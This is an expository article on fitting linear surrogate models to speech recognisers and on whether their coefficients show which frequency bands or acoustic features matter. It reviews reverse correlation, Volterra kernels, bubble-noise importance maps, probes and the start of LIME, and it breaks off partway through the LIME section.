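# Linear surrogate models of speech recognisers and whether their coefficients show feature importance

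## Speech recognisers, spectral features and surrogate models

A speech recogniser is a program that takes recorded speech and outputs labels for it. The labels may be words, the speaker's emotion, or phonemes, which are the few dozen basic sounds from which a language builds its words. Given a recording of the word "see", a phoneme recogniser should output /s/ for the hiss at the start and a vowel for the rest. Nobody can tell which frequencies led to the /s/ just by inspecting the recogniser, which is usually a neural network with a very large number of interacting parameters. One common approach is to fit a surrogate model, a much simpler and often linear model that approximates the recogniser's outputs. It has a single number, called a coefficient, for each input feature, such as the energy in one frequency band. The analyst then takes the bands with the largest coefficients to be the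 ones that mattered.

*The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice*, a review, describes an early study of two men and one woman whose /s/ and /z/ had spectral peaks between 3 and 8 kHz, while their "sh" sounds had peaks between 1 and 3 kHz. We would therefore expect a surrogate model that explains a recogniser's /s/ decision to have large coefficients on the high-frequency bands. But the study measured the sounds themselves, and the recogniser may identify /s/ from other cues, such as the absence of the low-frequency buzz that distinguishes /z/ from /s/, the vowel that follows, or hiss in the recording unrelated to speech.

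### From sound to class probabilities

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure samples, commonly 16,000 per second. Some recognisers work on these samples directly, but many convert them first. Pinto, Sivaram and colleagues describe the usual conversion in *Volterra Series for Analyzing MLP Based Phoneme Posterior Estimator*. A program slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, and each position of the window gives one frame. A Fourier transform splits the frame into its frequencies, and a bank of filters then collects the energy in each of a few dozen frequency bands. The bands are spaced along the mel scale, which follows human hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Finally, the program takes the logarithm of each band's energy. This gives one mel band energy for each band in each frame, and together these values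 form a mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other.

A band energy has a plain physical meaning, which makes it attractive as the unit of an explanation. Many recognisers instead use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which are more compact but lack this advantage because a further transform mixes the energies of different bands into each coefficient. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainability for Speech Models* that the choice of features also limits what an explanation can be about. They discuss earlier work that explained recognisers by marking stretches of the raw waveform, even though the recognisers took inputs with a frequency dimension. Such an explanation can locate the hiss in "see" in time but not in frequency.

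The network that Pinto and colleagues analysed is small enough to follow all the way through. It takes 26 bands over 17 frames, 442 energies in all, which cover 170 milliseconds of sound. Each of 1,000 hidden units computes a weighted sum of the 442 energies and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. For each of 39 phonemes the network then adds up the hidden units' outputs with another set of weights, which gives a score $s_k$ for phoneme $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into class probabilities, positive numbers that sum to one:

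$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The sigmoid and the softmax make this mapping nonlinear, so the effect of changing the energy in one band depends on the current energies in all the bands. Without the sigmoids, the scores would be weighted sums of the energies, and only the softmax would be nonlinear. If some extra energy raises the score of /s/ by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability $p$ of /s/ rises by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. This increase is $0.25\,\delta$ at $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.01\,\delta$ at $p = 0.99$, some 25 times less.

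Nonlinearity matters a lot in this network. When Pinto and colleagues derived the linear part of the scores from the network's weights and classified phonemes with that part alone, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 38.2%. Adding the quadratic terms raised it only to 43.7%. A linear model fitted directly to the network's outputs might imitate it better than one derived from a polynomial approximation of its internals, so these figures don't set an upper limit on how well a surrogate can do. But they give some idea of how much of a recogniser can lie outside its linear part.

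Newer recognisers are far larger and often begin in the same way. In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained and analysed a recogniser with 113 million parameters. It takes 80 mel band energies per frame, with the same 25-millisecond window and 10-millisecond step, or 8,000 numbers per second of speech. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) examines two systems, including OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, which has 1.55 billion parameters and also takes mel features. Such systems output text tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of each token depends on the earlier text as well as the sound. A surrogate built from band energies alone has to ignore the earlier text or hold it fixed. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024), a method for explaining speech-to-text systems, scores the sound and the earlier text separately for every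 token.

### Linear models and what people fit them to

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$g(x) = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j$$

For the network above, the $x_j$ would be the 442 band energies, and a linear model of the /s/ output would have 442 coefficients and an intercept $w_0$. The coefficient $w_j$ is the amount by which $g$ rises when $x_j$ rises by one unit and every other feature stays fixed. In speech, neighbouring bands seldom change on their own, so this condition is unrealistic.

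Least squares is the standard way to choose the coefficients. Given $n$ example sounds $x_i$, each with a target value $t_i$, it picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(t_i - g(x_i)\big)^2$$

Ridge regression adds a charge for large coefficients:

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(t_i - g(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2$$

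The analyst sets $\lambda$. A larger value pulls the coefficients towards zero, which keeps them from becoming very large when the examples don't determine them well, but makes the fit to those examples somewhat worse. The size of a ridge coefficient therefore depends on the analyst's choice of $\lambda$ as well as on the data.

Neither formula specifies what the targets $t_i$ are, and the meaning of the coefficients depends on that. In a surrogate, the targets are the recogniser's own outputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the original model $f$ as learning from inputs $X$ paired with true labels $y$, and the surrogate as learning from inputs $X_s$ paired with $f(X_s)$. The sounds in $X_s$ may be the recogniser's training sounds or quite different ones, and nobody has to label them. If the recogniser gives a mumbled /z/ a high probability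 of being /s/, a good surrogate reproduces the mistake.

With the true labels as targets, the same formula yields an ordinary linear classifier of speech. Its coefficients describe how band energies go with phonemes in the data, and the recogniser doesn't come into it. The two are easy to mix up because they can have identical features and, in one circumstance, identical coefficients. If an analyst fits both by plain least squares to the same sounds, the difference between them is

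$$w_{\text{surrogate}} - w_{\text{direct}} = C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(x,\; f(x) - y\big)$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the features (assuming it has an inverse) and $y$ is 1 for a true /s/ and 0 otherwise. So the two agree exactly when the recogniser's errors have no linear relation to the band energies, and come apart when they do.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared the two kinds of model on medical insurance costs rather than speech. He scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a target that a model accounts for. A neural network scored 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on those costs scored 0.78. A linear surrogate scored 0.92 on the network's outputs but only 0.67 on the true costs. Such a large gap between the two linear models suggests that the network's errors still varied systematically with its inputs. It also shows why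 an analyst shouldn't present a surrogate's coefficients as findings about the data, even when the surrogate imitates the network well.

Some recognisers are themselves linear, so their coefficients need to be distinguished from the surrogate's. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (2025) begins with linear classifiers trained on acoustic features to separate happy, angry, sad and neutral speech. It then explains their predictions with surrogates, fitted by ridge regression to the classifiers' outputs on altered recordings. The classifiers' coefficients apply to the acoustic features, while the surrogates' apply to the spectral components that the experimenters removed or kept.

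Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a classifier that takes a network's internal activations at some layer and predicts a property of the input, such as whether the current sound is voiced. The probe is trained on labels for that property supplied from outside the network, whereas a surrogate is trained to predict the recogniser's output from features of the sound. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes learned to predict a linguistic property from a model whose training task did not require it.

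### Global and local surrogates, and their uses

A global surrogate imitates the recogniser over many sounds. A local one imitates it only around a single sound, such as one recording of "see", and the analyst fits it to copies of that recording with some pieces removed. The two can disagree even when both are fitted well. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on a toy problem with two features, drew circles of different sizes around one point, and fitted a simple surrogate (a logistic regression) inside each circle. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes in the model's behaviour. For example, a recogniser might depend on the high bands in studio recordings and on something else over a telephone line, which cuts off most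 of the hiss. A global surrogate would blend the two into one set of coefficients that fits neither.

People want these explanations mostly because recognisers can be right for bad reasons. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a clinical example. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) The researchers trained detectors on the Pitt corpus, the largest publicly accessible set of recordings for Alzheimer's research, in which patients and healthy people describe a picture. A detector that received only the silent stretches of the recordings reached 98.9% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1%, so the detector had evidently relied on differences in recording conditions.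 Liu and colleagues found the fault by retraining on silence, without a surrogate. Large surrogate coefficients on frames without speech would have given a first hint with less work, if the coefficients could be trusted.

The same worry applies to forensic work. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that the distribution of silence in genuine and fake recordings can bias detectors of spoofed voices. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022) applies a local surrogate to a depression classifier. It overwrites randomly chosen input channels with random values and fits a ridge regression to the classifier's outputs. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) mention that local surrogates for audio had already been used to search for faults in datasets. Ranjan and colleagues name medical dictation and emergency response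 as settings where operators need to audit a recogniser.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the recogniser's on a stated set of inputs. For numerical outputs the usual measure is $R^2$ with the recogniser's output as the target:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the recogniser's average output on those inputs. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and a surrogate that always gives the average scores 0. The set of inputs is part of the result, since a surrogate that imitates the recogniser well on clean speech may fail on noisy speech.

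Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the way the recogniser's output depends on its input. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that the literature uses both words for how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour. Where an explanation can itself produce predictions, the paper measures faithfulness by how well those predictions approximate the model's. I think the distinction is still worth making for a linear surrogate whose coefficients people mean to read one by one.

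A surrogate can closely match the recogniser's outputs while using different features, such as a frequency band that is only correlated with the one the recogniser uses.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the program works, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

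Phonetics gives definite expectations about which parts of a spectrogram matter, so it is easy to mistake agreement with them for evidence of what a recogniser uses. In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci and colleagues masked parts of the spectrogram, measured how the recogniser's output changed, and kept the 3% of the grid with the strongest effect. For /s/ and /z/, these parts often lay above 4,000 Hz, as a phonetician would expect. That agreement makes the result plausible, but the evidence that the recogniser depends on those regions comes from the masking. The agreement was also far from complete, since the spectral peak of /s/ fell within the selected parts in 48.5% of cases for men and 54.5% for women.

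An analyst who fits a linear surrogate to the recogniser of "see" and finds the largest coefficients above 4,000 Hz has a plausible answer to the question of which frequencies decided the /s/, and can compute the surrogate's fidelity in a line of code. But the person who asked wanted a faithful answer, one that identifies the frequencies the recogniser actually used. Whether the coefficients provide one depends on when a large coefficient means an important feature.

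## Linear surrogates for a recogniser's behaviour as a whole

To get one set of coefficients for a whole recogniser, an analyst has to choose which sounds to use when fitting the linear model to the recogniser's behaviour. In natural speech, the energies in different frequency bands rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which bands the recogniser uses. Random noise removes these correlations, but it is unlike anything in the recogniser's training data. Researchers have tried both, and one group avoided the choice by deriving a linear model from a network's weights.

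### Averaging the inputs that trigger a phoneme

Reverse correlation comes from physiology. An experimenter plays noise to an animal, records when one of its auditory neurons fires, and averages the stretches of noise that came just before each firing. Pinto, Sivaram and Hermansky, in *Reverse Correlation for analyzing MLP Posterior Features in ASR*, applied the technique to a phoneme recogniser by treating its output for one phoneme as if it were a neuron.

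For a linear system the method is exact. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of recent inputs, with unknown weights $h$:

$$y(t) = \sum_s h(s)\,x(t-s)$$

Let the input be white noise, whose values have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and are uncorrelated from one moment to the next. Multiplying both sides by $x(t-\tau)$ and averaging over time gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x(t-\tau)\,y(t)\big] = \sum_s h(s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[x(t-\tau)\,x(t-s)\big] = \sigma^2 h(\tau)$$

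Every term with $s \neq \tau$ vanishes, because different moments of the noise are uncorrelated, and a single weight remains. When the output is a series of spikes at times $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the average on the left reduces to a sum over the spikes. Up to a constant of scale, this is the reverse-correlation formula:

$$h(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x(t_k - \tau)$$

Least squares is closely related and computes a surrogate's coefficients as $C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x))$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Under white noise, $C$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, so multiplying by $C^{-1}$ just means dividing by $\sigma^2$. If the recogniser is nonlinear, dividing by $\sigma^2$ still gives the best linear fit to its output, but only for white noise.

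The recogniser that Pinto and colleagues analysed belongs to the history of the field. In the late 2000s, a network with one hidden layer often supplied phoneme probabilities to a separate statistical model, which assembled them into words. This one started from the log energies in 19 frequency bands and passed each band through a set of filters spanning 101 frames, about a second of sound. Since it produced probabilities rather than spikes, the experimenters counted a phoneme as triggered whenever its probability exceeded a threshold such as 0.9. Writing $b = 1$ for the triggered moments and $b = 0$ for the rest, the average triggering input satisfies

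$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid b=1] - \mathbb{E}[x] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, b)}{P(b=1)}$$

So the averaged pattern minus the overall average is proportional to the covariance of each energy with the thresholded output. This difference must still be multiplied by $C^{-1}$ to give surrogate coefficients.

The omission matters most when the input is speech. Pinto and colleagues ran the test recordings of TIMIT, a standard corpus of read sentences with phoneme labels, through the recogniser. For /iy/, the vowel of "beat", they found that the average triggering pattern closely resembled the average of the sounds that really were /iy/. This didn't surprise them, since the training aimed at exactly that. But any accurate recogniser would give the same picture, whatever cues it used. For example, two bands might both be three units above average in every /iy/, while the recogniser's output depends on only one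 of them. The sounds that trigger it would still be /iy/ sounds, so the averaged pattern would show both bands three units above average.

With independent noise in each band, the unused band would average out. Pinto and colleagues therefore replaced the band energies with uniform noise, keeping each band within its range in the training data. Because these ranges differ, each band's average would need to be divided by that band's variance before bands were compared. The resulting pattern was too noisy to show whole, so they plotted single bands over time and reported that these curves had a shape similar to the expected one for all phonemes. Later they explain why noise fails to give a pattern close to the true one. These statements may both be fair, since a curve can keep its rough shape even when the rest of the pattern is very noisy, but they give no measure of similarity, so readers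 can only compare the curves by eye.

They attribute the messy result to training, which only places boundaries between phonemes and leaves huge regions of the input space empty. A point far from any real speech can therefore lie deep on the /iy/ side of a boundary and get a probability close to one. A generative model would reject such points because it learns where each phoneme's sounds lie. But it would also reject nearly all random noise, leaving hardly any samples to average.

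The noisy pattern may not have been a failure, though. Pinto and colleagues compared it with the average of real /iy/ sounds, which tests plausibility. If the network does classify many kinds of noise as /iy/, a faithful account of its behaviour on noise should look strange. But such an account is of limited use, because few people want to know how the network behaves on noise.

### A linear model from the network's own weights

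The same group, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, also tried a method that needs no test sounds, expanding the network as a Volterra series. *Volterra Series for Analyzing MLP Based Phoneme Posterior Probability Estimator* (Pinto, Sivaram and colleagues, 2008) gives the full derivation for the small phoneme network described in the previous section. A Volterra series is a power series for systems with memory. Its first-order term is linear in the inputs, its second-order term contains products of pairs of inputs, and so on. The coefficients of each term are its kernel, and the first-order kernel is the candidate for a linear explanation.

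To derive it, write $z_i = \sum_j v_{ij} x_j$ for the weighted sum of energies that reaches hidden unit $i$, $b_i$ for the unit's bias and $\phi$ for the sigmoid. The score of phoneme $k$ is then

$$s_k = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_{ki}\,\phi(b_i + z_i)$$

The sigmoid is the only obstacle to linearity here, so the next step replaces it with a polynomial, fitted separately for each hidden unit:

$$\phi(b_i + z_i) \approx a_{0i} + a_{1i} z_i + a_{2i} z_i^2 + a_{3i} z_i^3$$

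Pinto and colleagues used this cubic form. They fitted it by least squares over the range of inputs that each unit received on held-out speech, leaving out the 5% of values in the tails. Putting the polynomial into the formula for the score and collecting everything that multiplies a single energy $x_j$ gives the first-order kernel:

$$g_{kj} = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_{ki}\,a_{1i}\,v_{ij}$$

Each hidden unit contributes to the first-order kernel the product of its input weight for that energy, the linear coefficient of its polynomial, and its output weight for that phoneme. For example, a unit with values 2, 0.2 and 3 adds 1.2 to the kernel, and a unit with values −1, 0.1 and 4 subtracts 0.4. The second-order kernel has the same form, with $a_{2i}\,v_{ij}\,v_{ij'}$ in place of $a_{1i}\,v_{ij}$. It covers 97,903 distinct pairs of energies, too many to read one by one.

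The method also works for recognisers that take MFCCs as input. The transform that mixes the mel bands is linear, and the 2008 report shows how to combine it with the network's first layer of weights, so that the kernel again has one coefficient per band.

Pinto and colleagues trained the network on 153 minutes of TIMIT speech from 375 speakers and plotted four kernels. The kernel for /iy/ emphasised 200 to 300 Hz, where the vowel has its first formant (the lowest resonance of the vocal tract). The kernel for /eh/, the vowel of "bet", emphasised 400 to 500 Hz, also the region of the vowel's first formant. The kernels for /s/ and /z/ both emphasised high frequencies, but /s/ differed from /z/ in its lack of energy at low frequencies, where the voicing of /z/ lies.

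These kernels look much like the patterns phonetics describes. But an individual coefficient is less informative than it looks in the plots, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same multiple of a band's energy to all 39 scores leaves every probability unchanged. To the extent that the /s/ and /z/ kernels have equal weights at high frequencies, those weights cancel in the choice between the two sounds, which then depends on the low bands. Pinto and colleagues warn that the kernels needn't agree with phonetics in every respect, since they can only contain what the network learned for telling phonemes apart.

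The accuracies given in the previous section come from using the truncated series itself as a phoneme classifier, on 68 minutes of test speech from 168 speakers:

| Model | Phoneme classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-order (linear) series | 38.2% |
| Second-order (quadratic) series | 43.7% |
| Full network | 77.9% |

Picking one of the 39 phonemes at random would be right 2.6% of the time, so the linear series' accuracy of 38.2% shows that its kernel contains real information. But this figure and the network's 77.9% measure accuracy against the true labels, whereas fidelity is the linear series' agreement with the network. The network was right and the linear series wrong on at least 77.9 − 38.2 = 39.7% of the phonemes, so the two can have chosen the same phoneme in at most 60.3% of cases. A plot of the /iy/ kernel can therefore match the textbook even though the linear model often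 disagrees with the recogniser.

But the first-order kernel contains only the linear terms of a cubic approximation. It is generally not the best-fitting linear model, because dropping the higher terms also drops any linear trend they contain. For example, if $z$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cubic approximation of $z^3$ is $z^3$ itself, which has a linear coefficient of zero, while the least-squares line has a slope of 0.6.

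A less visible problem concerns the point around which the series expands. The network received energies normalised to mean zero and unit variance, but the kernels apply to the energies before normalisation. Converting from one to the other changes the linear coefficient of each hidden unit's polynomial to

$$\hat a_{1i} = a_{1i} - 2\Delta_i a_{2i} + 3\Delta_i^2 a_{3i}$$

where $\Delta_i$ depends on the mean energies. The quadratic and cubic coefficients thus leak into the linear one. Suppose that a score depends on a single log energy $x$ with mean 10, and equals $(x-10) + 0.1(x-10)^2$. At the mean, raising the energy raises the score with slope 1. Multiplied out, the formula becomes $0.1x^2 - x$, and its first-order coefficient is −1. Since these are log energies, measuring energy in a different unit shifts all of them by a constant, and a suitable shift would bring the coefficient back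 to +1. A reader of the kernel could get the sign of a band's effect wrong because of a choice of unit. The 2008 report doesn't list the mean energies, so it's hard to know how far this distorted the plots or contributed to the low accuracy of the linear series. Expanding around average speech would have avoided it.

The derivation is impractical for later recognisers anyway. In the conference version of the study, Pinto and colleagues note that it becomes complicated for a network with more than one hidden layer. They suggest estimating a related series, the Wiener series, by feeding the network white Gaussian noise and correlating the noise with its output. This again raises the problem of how a recogniser behaves on noise.

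### Letting speech through holes in the noise

A compromise is to keep the speech and hide parts of it at random. Michael Mandel developed a method for this called bubble noise, based on an idea from vision research, where experimenters showed people small patches of a face to learn which ones they used to recognise it. In *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines*, Trinh and Mandel mix a recording with noise loud enough to make it unintelligible, then turn the noise down by up to 80 decibels inside randomly placed ellipses, the bubbles, through which the speech can be heard. Each bubble is at most 350 milliseconds wide. They make hundreds of mixtures from the same recording and adjust the number of bubbles so that the listener, human or machine, gets about half of the mixtures right.

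For each point of the spectrogram they then calculate how closely its audibility goes with correct recognition. Audibility runs from 0 (full noise) to 1 (no noise). If $n_1$ mixtures led to correct recognition and $n_0$ did not, the correlation at frequency $f$ and time $t$ is

$$c(f,t) = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_0\, n_1}{(n_0+n_1)^2}}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the point's mean audibility in the two groups and $s$ is its standard deviation over all mixtures. Suppose a recogniser gets 500 of 1,000 mixtures right, and a point has a mean audibility of 0.35 in those and 0.25 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation is then about 0.17. The importance map consists of the points whose correlation is positive and statistically significant, usually at the 0.01 level.

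Statistical significance is a weak requirement when mixtures are easy to produce in large numbers. With 1,000 mixtures, a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant, although it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether the recogniser succeeds.

The map also differs from a set of regression coefficients because the calculation treats each point separately. Suppose recognition depends only on point A, and a nearby point B is usually inside the same bubbles, so their audibilities have a correlation of 0.8. If A's correlation with success is 0.5, B's will be about 0.4, and B will look important too. A joint regression with enough mixtures would give B a weight near zero. Trinh and Mandel mention earlier work that fitted joint weights for human listeners telling "aba" from "ada", and note that bubble noise needs fewer mixtures per recording. However, the map is blurred to roughly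 the size of a bubble.

This blur is much less harmful than the blur in averages of natural speech, because it comes from noise the experimenter designed. In that noise, points more than a bubble's width apart are nearly independent, even if speech energy at those points always rises together.

Each map explains the recognition of one word in one recording, so people compare many maps to learn about the recogniser as a whole. Trinh and Mandel did this with eight short sentences from a corpus of simple commands. An older recogniser, built on Gaussian mixture models, often depended on regions with little speech energy. Its map for "zero" covered 4 to 8 kHz, while human listeners relied on the high-energy region below 1 kHz. A neural recogniser had maps closer to the human ones, but it missed cues such as some abrupt transitions from silence to sound.

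Some of the maps show how much a region's importance depends on which sentences the listener or recogniser can choose from. Human listeners had to choose among eight sentences, and the important regions for the letter "R" in one of them included the starts of "white" and "six". Hearing those two words was enough to identify the sentence and hence the letter. For a neural recogniser that allowed all 64,000 sentences of the corpus, the map for "six" included a patch at 5 to 8 kHz before the first word of the sentence, which Trinh and Mandel call unreasonable. The patch may reflect a real quirk of the recogniser, or it may be due to chance. At the 0.01 level, about one in a hundred irrelevant points will appear important, and these false positives occur in patches because of the width of the bubbles.

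Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, gave the maps a more demanding test. They took 100 sentences from a corpus of recorded meetings, all of which their recogniser transcribed perfectly without added noise, and made 1,000 noisy mixtures of each. The recogniser was a standard neural system of the late 2010s, built with the Kaldi toolkit. Because it had made no mistakes on the clean sentences, any word it got right in noise also matched its clean output, so the maps describe what the recogniser needed to reproduce that output.

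For each target word, they covered everything outside the map with noise and checked whether the recogniser still recognised the word, then repeated the test with noise only over the map. For comparison, they used a rule that marks the points with the most speech energy between the start and end of the word. When noise covered the least important 89% of the speech energy, the recogniser recognised 29% of the target words if the bubble maps determined importance and 22% if the energy rule did.

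They combined the two tests in one score,

$$\frac{a_w - a_o}{1 - e_{\text{L}}} + \frac{a_o' - a_w'}{e_{\text{M}}}$$

where $a_w$ is the accuracy on the target word and $a_o$ the average accuracy on the other words when noise covers everything outside the map. The primed symbols are the same accuracies when noise covers the map itself. The shares of speech energy under the noise in the two tests are $e_{\text{L}}$ and $e_{\text{M}}$. A good map should keep the target word and lose the others in the first test, and do the opposite in the second. At their best thresholds, the bubble maps scored 6.5 and the energy rule 4.7.

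So the maps contain information about the recogniser beyond where the speech is loud. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the difference, because dividing by energy gives very small maps higher scores. If none of the other words survive, 29% accuracy with 89% of the energy covered contributes 2.6, while 10% accuracy with 98% covered contributes 5. The test also probably favours the bubble maps, because it hides speech with white noise, the same kind of noise used to produce them. And in the 89% comparison, the recogniser missed the word 71% of the time when it had only the region that the map marked as important.

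In 2024, Fucci and colleagues applied Mandel's technique, designed for older recognisers, to current speech-to-text models. They reimplemented it as a comparison for their own method and extended it to cover the earlier text on which each output token depends. After trying several settings, they chose ten bubbles per second, each about 0.43 seconds wide and 31 mel bands high. In a recogniser with 80 bands, one bubble spans more than a third of the frequency axis, so the map can't separate neighbouring bands.

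### Pitch, formants and other named measurements

A forensic expert comparing two voices thinks in terms of pitch, formants and hoarseness, and would rather have coefficients for those than for band energies. *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes*, by Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues (Interspeech 2023), presents surrogates with coefficients of this kind.

They worked with a speaker recogniser that someone can partly follow by hand. Its neural network turns each recording into 205 attributes, each present or absent. To decide whether two recordings come from the same person, the system computes a likelihood ratio for each attribute and multiplies the ratios together. This transparency reduces accuracy. On one test set, the equal error rate (the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common) was 3.7%, against 1.37% for a comparable opaque system.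 The attributes emerged from training, so nobody knew what any of them stood for.

Ben-Amor and colleagues described each recording with 88 automatic measurements, including pitch, the first three formants, loudness, and the small irregularities of the voice known as jitter and shimmer. For each attribute, they gathered recordings in which the network had detected it and an equal number from speakers in whom it never appeared. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, to tell the two groups apart. They scored each measurement with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the measurements by averaging what each one adds across different combinations of the others.

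The trees were right on 60 to 97% of the training recordings, depending on the attribute, and their accuracy was on average 11 percentage points lower on new speakers. Guessing would get 50%, so the weakest trees explain almost nothing. The comparison was also easier than the network's real task, because if a speaker showed the attribute in only some recordings, the others were left out. This removed many of the doubtful cases, so accuracy on all recordings might well be lower.

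A decision tree is not a linear model, but the second method in the paper is. Stepwise linear discriminant analysis builds a weighted sum of measurements that separates the two groups. It starts with none and at each step adds the measurement that separates them best, judged by a statistic called Wilks' lambda:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\det A}{\det(A+B)}$$

Here $A$ is the covariance within the groups and $B$ the covariance between them, so a small $\Lambda$ means that the groups lie far apart compared with their own spread. The selection stops at a significance threshold of 0.01. The procedure's targets are the network's attributes, which have no human labels, so it too is a surrogate in the sense used here.

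Ben-Amor and colleagues compared the measurements chosen by the discriminant analysis with those that made up 75% of the tree's Shapley contributions, and found about 80% agreement. They take this as strengthening confidence in the descriptions. The agreement makes it less likely that the choice of measurements was an accident of one method. However, the paper doesn't report how much agreement to expect by chance, which could be a lot if both methods keep many measurements. If the discriminant analysis kept 60 of the 88, for instance, a random selection would overlap with it by 68%. Both methods also used the same recordings, so if the network relied on some property of the voice that isn't among the 88, both could easily select the same measurements as proxies for it.

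That risk is greater here than with band energies, since the network never receives pitch or jitter as an input. A coefficient for pitch means that the attribute varies with pitch across speakers. Speakers who differ in pitch may also differ in formants, recording equipment and sex, and the network could be responding to any of these.

### Self-supervised speech models

Many current systems start from a self-supervised model such as wav2vec 2.0, which learns from large amounts of unlabelled audio before it is trained for a particular task. Searches of arXiv up to 2026 found no global surrogate fitted to the outputs of such a model, though conference proceedings outside arXiv may contain one. Local surrogates do exist. The models explained in *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* include an emotion classifier that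 takes its features from the last layer of wav2vec 2.0.

The nearest thing to a global surrogate is a linear model that predicts a network's hidden activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use ridge regression to predict the activations of wav2vec 2.0 from interpretable features, including pitch, formants, phoneme probabilities, speaker identity, and the grammar and meaning of the words. Their data are about 230,000 frames of speech. They call the method an encoding probe because it reverses the direction of an ordinary probe.

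An ordinary probe recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the phoneme with 70.3%, but the two tasks differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that the speaker is more important to the model. The encoding probe puts the features on a common scale. Shen and colleagues remove one group of features, refit the regression, and measure the increase in unexplained variance, $1 - R^2$, rather than reading importance off individual coefficients. If two groups contain much the same information, removing either one changes little, so the result reflects an overlap that would be hard to see from the coefficients. They stress that the method is observational and can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computations. In addition, its targets are activations, and a feature that explains much of their variance may have little influence on the model's final output.

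Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged a model's features over each recording and extracted the directions along which recordings differed most. Across a range of self-supervised models, the leading direction varied with pitch and associated characteristics such as gender, and others varied with loudness, noise or the second formant. When they changed recordings' values along these directions and synthesised speech from the result, the corresponding characteristic changed, mostly without affecting the others. This shows what the directions encode, but not whether a recogniser built on the model uses them.

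Another line of work builds the interpretable weights into the recogniser, so no surrogate is needed. *PhiNet* (2026) verifies speakers by averaging a network's features over each phoneme and comparing the two recordings phoneme by phoneme. Training sets a weight for each phoneme according to how well it distinguishes speakers, and the system uses these weights in its decision. However, the weights apply only to whole phonemes, so a forensic expert could learn from a high weight on /s/ that the /s/ sounds mattered to the match, but not which frequencies in them mattered. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) makes this point about ExPO, an earlier system with a similar design, whose explanations are learned similarity scores rather than named acoustic measurements.

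## Linear surrogates for a single prediction

An analyst can investigate why a recogniser output /s/ for one recording of "see" by deleting parts of the recording and measuring how the probability of /s/ changes. A local surrogate summarises the effects of many such deletions with one coefficient per part. The analyst deletes parts at random and independently of each other, so the surrogate's inputs aren't correlated the way band energies are in natural speech. But the damaged recordings may be almost as unlike the recogniser's training data as noise is.

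### LIME and SoundLIME step by step

Most local surrogates follow a procedure called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for text and images. "Model-agnostic" means it needs only the model's outputs. In one of their examples, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME traced one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

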